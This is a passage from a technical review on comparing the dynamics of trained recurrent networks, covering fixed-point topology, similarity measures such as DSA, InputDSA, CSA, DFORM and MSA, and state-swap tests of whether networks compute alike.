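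Because the networks along the walk also perform the task, small changes of weights can turn one topology into the other without a loss of good performance along the way. This also happens in Turner and colleagues' two-step example, but here the task is a standard memory task. In this case, counting fixed points revealed the change, although by CKA or DSA the undirected walks were no further from their anchors than independently trained networks are from one another.

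But the networks match the original less closely than the loss ceiling might suggest. Training had continued until the loss fell below 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the ceiling of 0.01 is 200 times that. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in an output that should be +1 or −1. An error of that size rarely changes the sign, and the networks compared from one anchor were all more than 99.9 per cent accurate.

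The task also required little memory. Each channel received a pulse with a probability of 0.3 at every step, so the average gap between pulses on a channel was about three steps, and fewer than one gap in a thousand exceeded 20 steps. In the 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the average gap was about 20 steps. A network needs an attractor much less if it only has to hold a bit for a few steps, so starting the walks from networks trained with rarer pulses would be a stronger test.

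HNC explores only the region connected to its starting point. To reach further, Huang and colleagues alternated steered walks with training from scratch, penalizing dynamical similarity to every network found so far. This gave a chain of eight networks, including the original anchor, all more than 99.9 per cent accurate. Two of those trained from scratch had no stable fixed points, and the last round produced networks with more stable fixed points than there are memories.

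Linear models fitted to the activity of the networks without stable fixed points had eigenvalues concentrated near +1 and −1. An eigenvalue of −1 reverses a deviation at every step, as in the pair of alternating units above. If these networks store memories in two-step cycles, a search for fixed points of the update applied twice would find those cycles, and the resulting points might look much like the usual cube. The networks would still have a different fixed-point topology, but their mechanism might be more familiar than "no stable fixed points" suggests.

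### Longer delays and disturbed states

Huang and colleagues tested the end point of one walk of each type under conditions that were rare or absent in training. They measured how well each network retained its output without input and recovered when they disturbed its state, and they also varied the size and frequency of the pulses. The table lists the weaknesses they report relative to the anchor or the other end points. A dash means they single out no weakness.

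| Test | Undirected | Steered by CKA | Steered by DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long period without input | – | – | Memory drifts |
| Disturbed state | – | Recovers less well | – |
| Weaker pulses | Fails before the anchor | – | Fails before the anchor |
| Stronger pulses | Loses accuracy | – | – |
| Rarer pulses | – | – | First to lose accuracy |

The networks gave nearly the same outputs in training conditions but had different weaknesses outside them. The missing fixed points don't predict these weaknesses well. The undirected network had lost all eight, yet its reported weaknesses involve pulse size, not delay length. Huang and colleagues note that its recurrent weights, measured by their largest eigenvalue, had grown stronger during the walk. By contrast, the network steered by DSA did have trouble with long delays.

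HNC enforces the match only on a finite set of inputs, so a difference on other inputs does not mean the method has failed. "Function-preserving" therefore refers only to the training behaviour, and behaviour on other inputs needs a separate test.

### Are these solutions artificial or fragile?

A network that performs a task without a given topology shows that the task does not require that topology, even if the network was trained to be unusual or pushed away from an ordinary solution. But such a contrived network may be a poor guide to what we should expect to find in a brain.

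The objection has some merit for context-dependent integration. In recordings from animals, relevant information has a stable linear encoding, as it does in the ordinary networks but not in the penalised ones. Qian and Pehlevan acknowledge this and reply that researchers need unrealistic solutions too, to learn when and why the simple ones agree with biology. They also suggest that a network could combine both kinds of solution in separate groups of units. This is a reasonable defence of the search, but the usual solution remains the better model of the recorded activity. The evidence is less one-sided for working memory, because recorded activity often changes throughout the delay.

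Memory without fixed points can also arise when training does not penalise similarity. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to store two noisy stimuli derived from handwritten digits, presented one after the other, and then report their sum. To classify each network, they stopped the trial at the end of a delay and let the network run on without input.

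| Where the state went after the delay | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at a fixed point that stored the memory | 703 | 46% |
| Drifted to a fixed point that did not store the memory | 534 | 35% |
| Approached a limit cycle | 182 | 12% |
| Depended on the stimulus | 105 | 7% |

In the second group, the state moved slowly towards the same fixed point whatever the stimulus, and the path it took encoded the memory. These networks retained the memory for delays up to about twice the trained length, then gradually lost it. The first group retained it however long the delay.

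The ranking reversed when Ghazizadeh and Ching added noise to the first stimulus. Networks that stored memories at fixed points soon failed, because the noise pushed the state into the region of the wrong attractor. Networks that relied on slow drift or a limit cycle tolerated noise with more than ten times the variance of the stimulus. Which networks are fragile therefore depends on the disturbance, and testing only long delays would have made the fixed-point networks look more robust.

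Huang and colleagues also tested whether further training would restore the original solution. They trained the networks from the ends of the steered walks on the flip-flop task for another 8,000 steps, using ordinary gradient descent without steering. The loss fell, but the networks stayed distant from the anchor in representation or dynamics, whichever the walk had changed, and their weights moved no closer to the anchor's. Gradient descent rarely finds these solutions from a random start, but training that began at them did not return the networks to the original solution.

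The frequencies in Ghazizadeh and Ching's table depend on how they trained the networks. They corrected the network's output only during the delays and at the end of each trial, and the slow-drift solution did not appear without this restriction. Strong random feedback from the outputs to the network tended to produce fixed-point memories, while weak feedback produced only slow drift and limit cycles.

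## Measures that compare the flow instead of the fixed points

A transition graph shows where a network's state ends up, but not how fast it gets there or how inputs change its path. It is also of little use for networks that store information without stable fixed points. Several newer measures therefore compare the flow, the rule that determines where each state moves next. Some estimate the flow from recorded activity, and others require the network's equations. Each measure fixes only some of the failures of fixed-point topology, and its score depends on which states or inputs the researcher samples.

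### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which needs only recordings of activity at evenly spaced times. The procedure is:

1. Join each state to the states just before it, making one long vector. This is called delay embedding, and the number of states joined is the number of delays.
2. Find the r directions in which these vectors vary most, and rescale the activity along each to the same variance. The number r is the rank.
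3. Fit a matrix A by least squares so that multiplying the rescaled vector v_t by A predicts the next one: v_{t+1} ≈ A v_t.
4. Do the same for the second network, and compute the distance

d(A₁, A₂) = min_C ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖,

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The method is based on the Koopman operator, which describes any system, even a nonlinear one, by a linear rule acting on infinitely many functions of its state. The matrix A is a finite approximation to that operator. Delays supply the extra functions, and they also help when some neurons are unrecorded, because a neuron's recent history carries information about the others.

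The form C A₂ C⁻¹ rotates both the states and the arrows that show where they move. Using C A₂ instead would rotate only the arrows, which could turn an attractor into a repeller.

Two linear memories with two units each show what the distance adds to topology. Their update matrices are

A₁ = [0.99, 0; 0, 0.5] and A₂ = [0.5, 0; 0, 0.9],

with a semicolon between rows. Each network has a single attractor at the origin, so their transition graphs are identical. Subtracting the matrices directly gives a distance of 0.63, but most of that arises because the slow direction is the first axis in one network and the second axis in the other. A quarter turn swaps the axes of the second network and reduces the distance to 0.09, the minimum. What remains is the difference between 0.99 and 0.9. After 20 steps, the first network retains 82 per cent of a value stored along its slow direction and the second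 retains 12 per cent.

The distance is a poor guide to the size of such a difference. Decay factors of 0.999 and 0.99 are only 0.009 apart, but a memory with the first factor lasts ten times as long. The distance is larger, 0.1, between factors of 0.5 and 0.4, even though both memories fade within a few steps. Recording the activity once every 100 steps would raise the first distance from 0.009 to 0.54, so the sampling interval should match the time scale that matters for the task.

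### The original tests

Ostrow and colleagues' main test of DSA on trained networks used 240 networks, each with 50 units, that had learned the 3-bit flip-flop. The networks varied in architecture, activation function and learning rate, and all received the same 64 input sequences. With 75 delays and a rank of 100, the DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier using them could identify a network's architecture or activation function only slightly better than chance. Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of states onto another and measures the remaining mismatch, separated the networks by both architecture and activation function.

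This shows that DSA is insensitive to much of the geometry that varies between architectures. It can't show that DSA tracks function better than fixed points do, because the test treated the shared topology reported by Maheswaranathan and colleagues as the correct answer. All the networks also received the same pulses, so part of the agreement could come from the input. The test can't show how much, because it didn't include untrained networks for comparison.

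The reverse test used three small systems with different dynamics: one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single attractor. Ostrow and colleagues chose inputs that gave all three the same average trajectory, and Procrustes analysis could not separate them. DSA did, because it used individual noisy runs. The inputs cancelled the internal dynamics on average, but each run's deviation from the average still grew or shrank according to the system's own flow. A fixed-point search would also separate these systems, but it would need their equations.

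Two further tests used a model of head direction with a ring attractor. Bending the ring smoothly barely changed the DSA distance, which had a standard deviation of 0.0175, compared with 0.13 for Procrustes. Cutting the ring open to make a line produced a large jump in the DSA distance. The jump came about 90 per cent of the way from line to ring, before the ring had fully closed, so the distance does not mark the exact point at which the topology changes.

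### What DSA depends on and what it misses

With too few delays, the linear model cannot capture nonlinear motion. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) describes the need to tune the delay as a practical difficulty. Ostrow and colleagues tested ten flip-flop networks and found that more delays and a higher rank improved the fit, though the gains levelled off fairly quickly. A meaningful comparison requires a good fit, but a good fit guarantees only that A predicts the recorded activity.

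That activity may cover too little of the state space. Suppose every recorded run of the one-bit memory h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}) stays close to the attractor at +0.96. Deviations shrink to about a sixth at each step, as they would in a linear unit with a decay factor of one sixth, which has no second memory. After subtracting the mean, DSA would give a distance near zero between the two units.

These measures can also confuse different networks when the recorded activity is at rest. If a noiseless one-bit memory rests at one of its two attractors in every run, the next state always equals the present one, and the best linear model has an eigenvalue of 1. A perfect line attractor at rest gives the same model. Adding delays doesn't help, because the history is constant too. Noise would distinguish the two networks, since a small push dies away in the first and persists along the line in the second.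 A fixed-point search can distinguish them without noise, so it is more informative here.

DSA also leaves out the readout. The two versions of Anselmi's adding network pass through identical states, so their DSA distance is zero, even though they give different answers on a long enough sum.

#### Rotations are the wrong class of match

*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues that a DSA distance, whether small or large, does not settle whether two systems are conjugate. A change of coordinates between two systems determines how every function of the state transforms, and the resulting matrix need not be a rotation. Conversely, many rotations do not correspond to any change of coordinates.

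The first problem makes equivalent systems look different. The update matrices [0.9, 0; 0, 0.5] and [0.9, 1; 0, 0.5] describe the same system in straight and skewed coordinates, but the DSA formula, applied directly to them, gives a distance of 0.85, more than nine times the distance between the two memories above. The full procedure can remove a linear skew like this one through its rescaling step if the rank is high enough to keep every direction, but it can't be relied on to remove a nonlinear distortion.

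Godara and colleagues tested that case on a system that shrinks towards one point, viewed through coordinates with a smooth ripple. They used 100 delays and a rank of 20. As the ripple grew, the DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the underlying system never changed. Raising the rank did not remove the error. The earlier ring test may have missed this problem because activity went round the ring at a constant speed, so every neuron's signal repeated with the same period however the ring was bent.

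To illustrate the second problem, they give two systems that shift an infinite sequence of symbols by one place at each step, one using two symbols and the other three. Their full Koopman operators match under a rotation, but the first system has 2ⁿ sequences that repeat every n steps and the second has 3ⁿ, so the systems can't be conjugate. The example proves that matching operators don't guarantee conjugacy, but it is far from anything a trained network does.

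Their alternative, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), starts from a family of candidate coordinate changes. For each candidate, it computes the matrix P that the change implies and measures how far PA₁ is from A₂P. On the rippled system, the CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08. However, Godara and colleagues gave CSA a family that contained the true coordinate change, which nobody would know for two trained networks.

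The choice of family also determines which differences count. Godara and colleagues mention monotone polynomials as one option. If the family includes h(x) = x³, CSA will match a unit with a decay factor of 0.9 to one with a factor of 0.729, which is 0.9³. Like conjugacy, CSA then misses differences in time scale that DSA can detect.

### Making DSA faster

The search for the best C is slow and can stop before it finds the minimum, which makes similar networks look different. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduced fastDSA, which offers three faster ways to search. It also chooses the rank automatically, by discarding directions that are no stronger than expected from noise.

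In both ring tests, the fastDSA variants behaved like DSA and ran faster. The results section gives a speedup of about 15 times, but the discussion gives at least 150 for one of the tests, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Behrad and colleagues also tried pairs of matrices whose true distance was zero. The Landing variant found a distance below 0.001 more often than the original DSA, while the other two variants became unreliable for matrices larger than 2 × 2. All these matrices were symmetric, unlike those DSA usually fits to a network, so it would be wise to repeat a search from several starting points with any variant.

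Comparing only the eigenvalues of A₁ and A₂ takes less computation. Behrad and colleagues built two nonlinear systems with identical eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. A measure based on eigenvalues separated them poorly, but fastDSA succeeded.

The automatic rank is least reliable when the data have very little noise, because the method estimates the noise level from the data and then keeps too many directions. Simulations of trained networks often have no noise, so researchers using them should check that the result holds for several ranks.

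### Separating internal dynamics from inputs

DSA attributes all motion to the network itself. Two identical networks that receive different inputs can therefore look different. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, extended the method by fitting a model with a separate term for the input u_t:

v_{t+1} ≈ A v_t + B u_t.

A brief unit pulse moves the state by B. One step later the effect is AB, then A²B, and so on. InputDSA lists these responses in a matrix K = (B, AB, A²B, …) for each network and finds the rotation C that minimises ‖CK₁ − K₂‖². This problem has a direct solution, so InputDSA avoids DSA's slow search. The same C gives a state distance, ‖CA₁C⁻¹ − A₂‖², and an input distance, ‖CB₁ − B₂‖².

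For example, the units h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + 3x_t and h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + 5x_t have the same fixed point and decay. Their state distance is 0 and their input distance is 4. If fitted to each context separately, the method should also distinguish the three ways of selecting evidence that Pagan and colleagues described, because any two of them differ in their responses over time to relevant pulses, irrelevant pulses, or both.

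Flip-flops are harder for the model because it assumes that a given input always adds the same displacement, but a pulse of +1 flips a low bit and does almost nothing to a high one. In the counter built from the same recurrent weights, the effect of a pulse depends on the whole count. Huang and colleagues list much the same limitation for inputs that multiply the state instead of adding to it.

One test of InputDSA used simulated networks with 20 units, only two of which were recorded. Two internal dynamics and two input matrices gave four systems, and each was run with four different inputs. In one example, grouping the runs by their true internal dynamics gave a silhouette score of 0.94 with InputDSA and 0.6 with DSA. The score for the input distance was 0.83, but it fell to 0.19 with a simpler fitting method that did not separate the direct effect of an input from its delayed effect through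 the 18 unrecorded units.

The true input to a brain area is rarely known, so Huang and colleagues also tried substitutes. In networks trained to control reaching movements, the state distances hardly depended on the choice of substitute, and even random inputs gave similar results. The input distances were accurate only when the substitute resembled the real input. The state distances are therefore more trustworthy than the input distances when a researcher uses the position of an animal's hand as a stand-in for sensory input.

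### Learning a change of coordinates

DFORM, a method by Chen and colleagues, compares the equations of two networks, dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = g(y), without a linear approximation. It trains another neural network, φ, to convert the first network's coordinates into the second's. This network combines a linear map with a smooth, invertible deformation. At each sampled state, DFORM uses φ to convert the vector f(x) into the second network's coordinates and measures its angle to the vector g there. It then does the same in the other direction. The orbital similarity is the average cosine of the angle in whichever direction gives the lower average, so it is 1 if the vectors line up everywhere.

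In a test on two oscillators whose limit cycles had different shapes, DFORM reached an alignment of 0.904 with a linear φ and 0.971 with a nonlinear one. It therefore detected a shared cycle that a list of fixed points would omit. For pairs of 16-dimensional linear systems, the similarity was generally above 0.8 when both had the same number of unstable directions, and it fell as the difference in that number grew.

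DFORM compares only angles, so it ignores speed unless the user changes the loss. The systems dx/dt = −x and dx/dt = −0.01x have a similarity of 1, although the second holds a value a hundred times as long. The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' comparison of a line attractor with four altered versions of it, two with a single attractor and two with several. The original was fairly similar to both kinds, which is consistent with small alterations barely affecting memory over a short trial. But in each pair of altered versions, a weak alteration and one three times as strong were almost perfectly similar, even though the stronger one presumably loses its memory sooner.

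Training can also produce a poor φ. Many maps align the flow equally well near one fixed point, and some of them put the other fixed points in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues trained from five random starts and kept the best result, which usually solved the problem.

DFORM can fully align two networks only if they have the same dimension. Otherwise, it matches the larger network to a small template. With a two-dimensional oscillator as the template, DFORM located an unstable limit cycle in an 18-dimensional system, which running the system forward or backward could not have revealed. In 30 models of 100 units each, fitted to human brain scans, a score of about 0.8 against an oscillator template separated the models with a stable limit cycle from those without one. Template matching can therefore detect limit cycles, the most serious omission from a transition graph, but only if the researcher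 tries the right template.

### One model for many networks

The measures so far compare networks two at a time. Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, instead train one shared network, the meta-model, to imitate a whole collection. The meta-model receives the usual input plus a short list of numbers, θ, that tells it which network to imitate. For network n, training adjusts the meta-model, θ_n and a map V_n to reduce

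‖V_n(h̃_t) − h_t‖² + λ · (difference in output),

averaged over time and over a set of inputs. Here h_t is the state of network n, h̃_t is the state of the meta-model, and λ sets how much the outputs matter. Two networks count as similar if their values of θ are close.

This is the only measure discussed here that compares outputs as well as states, so in principle it could detect a faulty readout. But it would detect the error in Anselmi's adder only if the inputs included a sum with more than a thousand digits.

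In networks trained to classify film reviews, the values of θ separated GRUs from vanilla RNNs and grouped the GRUs by how much training data they had received. Setting θ halfway between the values for two networks produced a working network with similar accuracy. When Cotler and colleagues varied λ for a collection of image classifiers, the classifiers grouped by amount of training data at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0. At least some of the separation therefore comes from differences in what the networks output rather than in how they work inside.

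### A measure that keeps some geometry

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, take the opposite approach to topology. Their metric similarity analysis (MSA) measures how a network stretches small differences between inputs. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's state with respect to the inputs, then G = JᵀJ gives the squared distance between the states that two nearby inputs produce. To compare two networks at one input, MSA finds the directions in which the ratio of their squared stretches is largest and smallest, λ_max and λ_min, and computes

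1 − √(λ_min / λ_max).

MSA then averages this value over all inputs. Suppose one network responds equally to two input angles. If a second network responds twice as strongly as the first to one angle and equally strongly to the other, the ratios are 4 and 1 and the distance is 0.5. If it responds twice as strongly to both, the distance is zero. To compare dynamics, MSA treats time as one more input, so a difference in speed relative to the other input directions also affects the distance.

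They applied MSA to two kinds of network, a vanilla RNN and a state-space model, that had to remember two angles through a delay of variable length and then reproduce them. The state-space model's recurrent updates are linear, with the nonlinearity between its layers. Linear updates can't create the ring-shaped or doughnut-shaped attractors that usually store angles, so the two kinds must solve the task differently. The arrangement of states stayed much the same throughout the delay in the RNN but kept changing in the state-space model.

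Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino then compared networks before and after training. MSA separated them by both architecture and whether they had been trained. Representational similarity analysis, which compares only the arrangement of states, scored a trained RNN as equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models. DSA distinguished the architectures better but scored untrained RNNs as the most similar to trained state-space models. An untrained network can't do the task, so this is a serious error if the score is meant to reflect function.

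Because it is this sensitive, MSA lacks the main advantage of topology. Stretching a ring of fixed points changes the score even if the network remembers just as well. MSA also needs a continuous range of inputs and a way to calculate the derivatives, so it is hard to apply to brain recordings.

### Which failures each measure repairs

| Measure | What it needs | Time scales | Effect of inputs | Readout |
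|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA and fastDSA | Recorded activity | Compared | Mixed with internal dynamics | Ignored |
| InputDSA | Recorded activity and inputs | Compared | Compared, if additive | Ignored |
| CSA | Recorded activity and candidate coordinate changes | Depends on the candidates | Not separated | Ignored |
| DFORM | Equations of both networks | Ignored by default | Constant inputs only | Ignored |
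| Dynamical model embedding | Activity and outputs on chosen inputs | Compared on those inputs | Compared on those inputs | Compared on those inputs |
| MSA | Derivatives over a continuous range of inputs | Compared | Compared over that range | Ignored |

These measures can all detect an oscillation if the samples include it. Like a fixed-point search, they can also all miss an attractor that the network reaches only after a large disturbance. For two networks with known equations, it therefore makes sense to use both a flow measure and a fixed-point search.

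### Do the scores follow function better?

InputDSA provides the most direct evidence in favour. Huang and colleagues trained 15 networks by reinforcement learning to steer a simulated fly to the source of an odour. They compared the five best, which succeeded in 20 to 65 per cent of attempts, with five that never succeeded. The successful networks resembled one another in how they responded to inputs and differed clearly from the unsuccessful ones, but the internal dynamics of the two groups did not differ significantly. A comparison of fixed points without input would probably have missed the difference in how the networks responded to inputs.

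Each network's movements determined which odours it received next. A network that never finds the source probably meets the odour less often, so the method has less data for estimating its response. This difference in data could account for some of the variety among the failures. Replaying the same sequence of odours to all ten networks would remove the problem.

The evidence for DSA is mixed. Behrad and colleagues cite work that used it to link changes in a network's dynamics during learning to the structure of the task and to performance. The flip-flop networks from the previous section, whose weights researchers had changed gradually, provide a small test. DSA was better than the number of fixed points at predicting which of these networks would lose a memory over long delays. But one network failed on weaker pulses even though its DSA distance from the original was ordinary.

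A low DSA distance also does not guarantee similar behaviour outside the training range. In the networks that Huang, Singh and colleagues trained, stronger feature learning reduced the DSA distances but did not consistently make the errors on longer trials more alike. Including untrained networks in the comparison is an easy precaution. If they score as close to the trained networks as the trained networks do to one another, the score probably reflects the shared inputs or architecture.

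## Testing whether two networks with the same topology compute alike

The best way to test whether two networks with the same fixed-point graph also compute alike is to try to make them behave differently. Quick tests should come first, because a failure makes the slower ones unnecessary.

### Controls

Comparing trained networks with an untrained network of the same architecture shows how much of the match comes from the architecture alone. Trained networks pass this control easily in the flip-flop task, because they have eight attractors and a network with weak random weights has one. The control matters more in tasks where trained networks also have a single fixed point for each input, such as the sine-wave task. If untrained networks have the same graph in such a task, a match between trained networks is not evidence about how they do it.

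A stricter control for the flip-flop is a network trained on a different task that also requires eight memories, such as counting pulses up to seven and starting again from zero. If this network has the same graph as the flip-flop networks, the graph reflects how much the networks can store but not what they do with it.

We can check the analysis itself on a network whose mechanism we know. Three unconnected one-unit memories have 27 fixed points, and we can work out their response to any pulse by hand. Renumbering the units and reversing the signs of some of them, along with their weights, gives an exactly equivalent network, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A test that finds a difference between the two networks is faulty. A test of function should also distinguish between the flip-flop and counter described earlier, even though they share all their recurrent weights.

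### A table of input-driven transitions

The next step is to record what each input does to each memory. For the 3-bit flip-flop, each trial starts the network at one of its eight attractors, delivers a single pulse of +1 or −1 on one channel, returns the input to zero and records where the state settles. Testing all six possible pulses at each attractor gives a table of 48 entries. At each attractor, three of the six pulses match the sign already stored for their channel, so 24 entries should show no change. The other 24 should show exactly one flipped bit.

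A network that did not respond to any pulse would get half the table right, so the two halves need separate scores. The table below gives both scores for three hand-built networks that all have the usual graph at zero input.

| Network | Correct entries among the 24 that should not change | Correct entries among the 24 that should flip one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 24 | 24 |
| Counter driven by the first channel | 20 | 4 |
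| Flip-flop whose threshold exceeds the pulse size | 24 | 0 |

The counter responds only to positive pulses on the first channel. It behaves correctly as a flip-flop only when such a pulse raises its lowest bit from low to high, or when it ignores input that should have no effect. The network in the last row could be three copies of the earlier one-unit memory with a weight of 2, which fail with pulses of size 1.5 but pass every test in the table with pulses of size 2.

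Varying the pulse size therefore gives more information than a single table. Raising it in small steps gives a threshold for each of the 24 flips, which can then be compared between the two networks. Pulses can also arrive together, and the 26 combinations across three channels make 208 entries. Testing two single pulses in quick succession makes 288 entries for each gap between them. These pairs matter because the basic table starts from rest, whereas a network doing its task may receive a pulse before it has settled.

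Longer delays test whether the eight memories are attractors or only slow points, so it makes sense to measure the table again after delays 10 and 100 times as long as the longest in training.

Disturbing the state can separate networks that pass all the earlier tests. After a pulse of size 2, the one-unit memory with a weight of 2 is at +0.08, just past its border, while the one with a weight of 1.5 is at +0.61. A disturbance of −0.1 at that moment sends the first back to its old memory but not the second. The unusual flip-flop networks of Huang and colleagues also failed different tests from one another, so no single test can replace the others.

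Context-dependent integration needs a different table because its memory is continuous. One could combine five positions along the line attractor with two contexts, two streams and two signs of evidence, which makes 40 entries. Each entry would record how far a pulse has moved the state after one step and after many. The one-step measurement matters because the ways of selecting evidence that Pagan and colleagues described can differ at first but agree in the long run.

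### Moving a state from one network to the other

Two networks that pass all these tests may still have different mechanisms. A further test is to stop the first network partway through a trial, convert its state into the second network's coordinates with a learned map, and let the second network continue from there. If the two networks hold the relevant information in matching form, the second should continue as the first would have.

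Grant (2025) did this in *Model Alignment Search* with networks trained on number tasks. In the main task, the network receives 1 to 20 tokens of three kinds, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end token. The GRUs had 128 units and were more than 99.99 per cent accurate.

The method learns a matrix for each network, Q₁ and Q₂, which rotates (and may reflect and rescale) its states so that the shared information lies in the first d coordinates. To move that information from a state h₂ of the second network into a state h₁ of the first, it computes

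h₁′ = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + D Q₂h₂],

where D keeps the first d coordinates and sets the others to zero. If the second network has received three tokens and the first has received seven, the first should carry on from three after the swap. Training uses swaps in both directions between the networks, and also swaps within each network, which discourage the matrices from relying on activity that has no effect on behaviour. The score is the share of new swaps after which the network gets every predictable token right, and Grant reports it for the worst direction. The idea extends Distributed Alignment Search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which matches a network's states to the variables of a hand-written program.

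Behaviour transferred well between GRUs trained from different random starts, and transferring as few as four coordinates could be enough. Grant then transferred only the count between GRUs trained on different tasks, such as responding with the number of tokens modulo 4 or rounded to a multiple of 3. These transfers were less accurate than the match between each network's own count and a program. The networks therefore seem to encode number differently, although they all have to count the same kind of tokens. Each task had only two networks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

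Transfer results can also contradict a similarity score. CKA gave a fairly high similarity between the hidden states of GRUs and small transformers trained on the same task, but swapping states between them scored low. The transformers recompute the count from all the earlier tokens at every step, so changing the latest state has little effect. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) replaced that state entirely in similar transformers, and the transformers continued their original behaviour in 96 per cent of trials.

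Model stitching, an older method, is an easier test to pass. It uses a one-way map to replace the receiving network's whole state. In Grant's comparison, a stitching map of rank 2 worked almost perfectly. Such a map only has to produce one workable state for each behaviour, and it can rely on information that the first network stores but never uses.

For the flip-flop, moving settled states adds almost nothing to the 48-entry table. If both networks are correct on every entry, any map that takes each attractor to the neighbourhood of its counterpart will produce correct behaviour from then on. Moving a state mid-transition, or moving only one of the three bits, is more informative.

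The most demanding version tests whether φ(F(h, x)) = G(φ(h), x) at every step, for states and inputs not used to fit the map φ. At a constant input, a map that sends every state to one fixed point of G satisfies this equation exactly. Cotler and colleagues avoided a similar problem by mapping their meta-model's states onto those of the trained networks, because a map in the other direction could have reduced the error by shrinking everything to zero. When both networks are already trained, such a map can be detected by dividing the error by the variance of the mapped states.

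Comparisons with a brain are harder, because experimenters can usually record its activity but not set it. Grant simulated this by treating one GRU as read-only during training and using its recorded states as targets for the map. Transfers into the read-only network worked better with this method than with stitching. Confirming that such a map works in a real brain would still require stimulating neurons.

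### When the map creates the match

A flexible map can make two networks appear to agree when they do not. Grant, Goodman and McClelland compared GRUs with two programs for the number task. One keeps a single count that goes up as tokens arrive and down during the response. The other counts input tokens and response tokens separately and stops when the two counts are equal. The table gives the share of successful swaps for one variable from each program, in two versions of the task.

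| Variable | Different input and response tokens: rotation | Different tokens: linear map | Same token for both: rotation | Same token: linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single count, up then down | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Count of input tokens only | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

With a rotation, the single-count program fits clearly better in the first version of the task. With a general linear map, both programs fit well, so a successful swap no longer shows which one the network uses. This is probably because the single count is the difference between the other program's two counts, and a linear map can compute differences. Even with a linear map, a third program, which tracks progress as a fraction of the total, reached only 72 and 89 per cent in the two versions.

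A low score with a rotation does not prove that the mechanisms differ. Rotations preserve right angles, so they can fail on a network that stores two variables along directions that are not perpendicular. Swaps in the GRUs also became gradually less accurate for larger counts and for larger differences between the two counts, so a single average can hide where the match fails.

Nonlinear maps are far more permissive. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The test used new examples, so holding out data is not a sufficient safeguard, and the same kind of map also has to be fitted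 to an untrained network as a comparison.

Even a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network. Suppose a network stores the same bit in two memory units, and only the first drives the output. A linear map can read the bit from the second unit and write it to both. Every swap then succeeds, even though silencing the second unit would not change the output.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found such a case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, when it did two-digit addition. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a variable that seemed to record whether to carry a 1, and swapping it changed the answer by ten, as expected. Yet removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They also proved that rotations can create false matches, though under stricter conditions. It is therefore useful to also remove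 the transferred part and check that performance drops, although a network may compensate for the loss.

A swap can also create a state that the network never reaches by itself, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows for a wide range of cases. For example, if a network stores angles on a ring of radius 1, moving the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is off the ring. If the state returns straight to the ring, it settles at 45 degrees, an angle that neither original state stored. The score should therefore be reported with the distance from each swapped state to the nearest state the network reaches by itself.

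### Function and representation in linear networks

A failed transfer may only mean that two networks arrange the same information differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this possibility exactly in two-layer linear networks without recurrence, where the hidden activity is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity but not the output. They could even arrange the hidden states in the shape of an elephant without adding any error. Networks with the same hidden activity can also compute different functions, because W₂ can differ.

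They then asked which advantages would remove this freedom. Good performance on new data does not. Nor does robustness to noise in the input, because such noise adds ½σ²‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected error (σ² is its variance), and this depends only on the overall function. Noise in the weights does remove it. With suitably scaled noise, the added error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs. This sum depends on how the two layers divide the work. If a single hidden unit has to copy an input of size 1, with W₁ = a and W₂ = 1/a, the sum is 2 when a = 1 and about 100 when a = 10.

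In the networks most robust to weight noise, the training data determine the hidden activity up to a rotation or reflection. If two such networks have different patterns of similarity between their hidden states, they must produce different outputs on the training data. Networks with the same pattern can still produce different outputs, because rotating a network's outputs changes the function it computes without changing the pattern.

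Braun and colleagues found similar effects in ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. For example, adding idle units left the output unchanged but made the networks more sensitive to weight noise. The study did not include recurrent networks.

Recurrent networks can also differ internally while producing the same outputs. A linear RNN with recurrent weights W, input weights B and readout C produces the same outputs as one with QWQ⁻¹, QB and CQ⁻¹, for any invertible Q, and the two have the same eigenvalues. Idle units can have a larger effect in a recurrent network than in a feedforward one. If we add a one-unit memory to the ideal flip-flop and connect it to nothing else, the number of attractors rises from 8 to 16 and the number of fixed points from 27 to 81, but the outputs stay the same.

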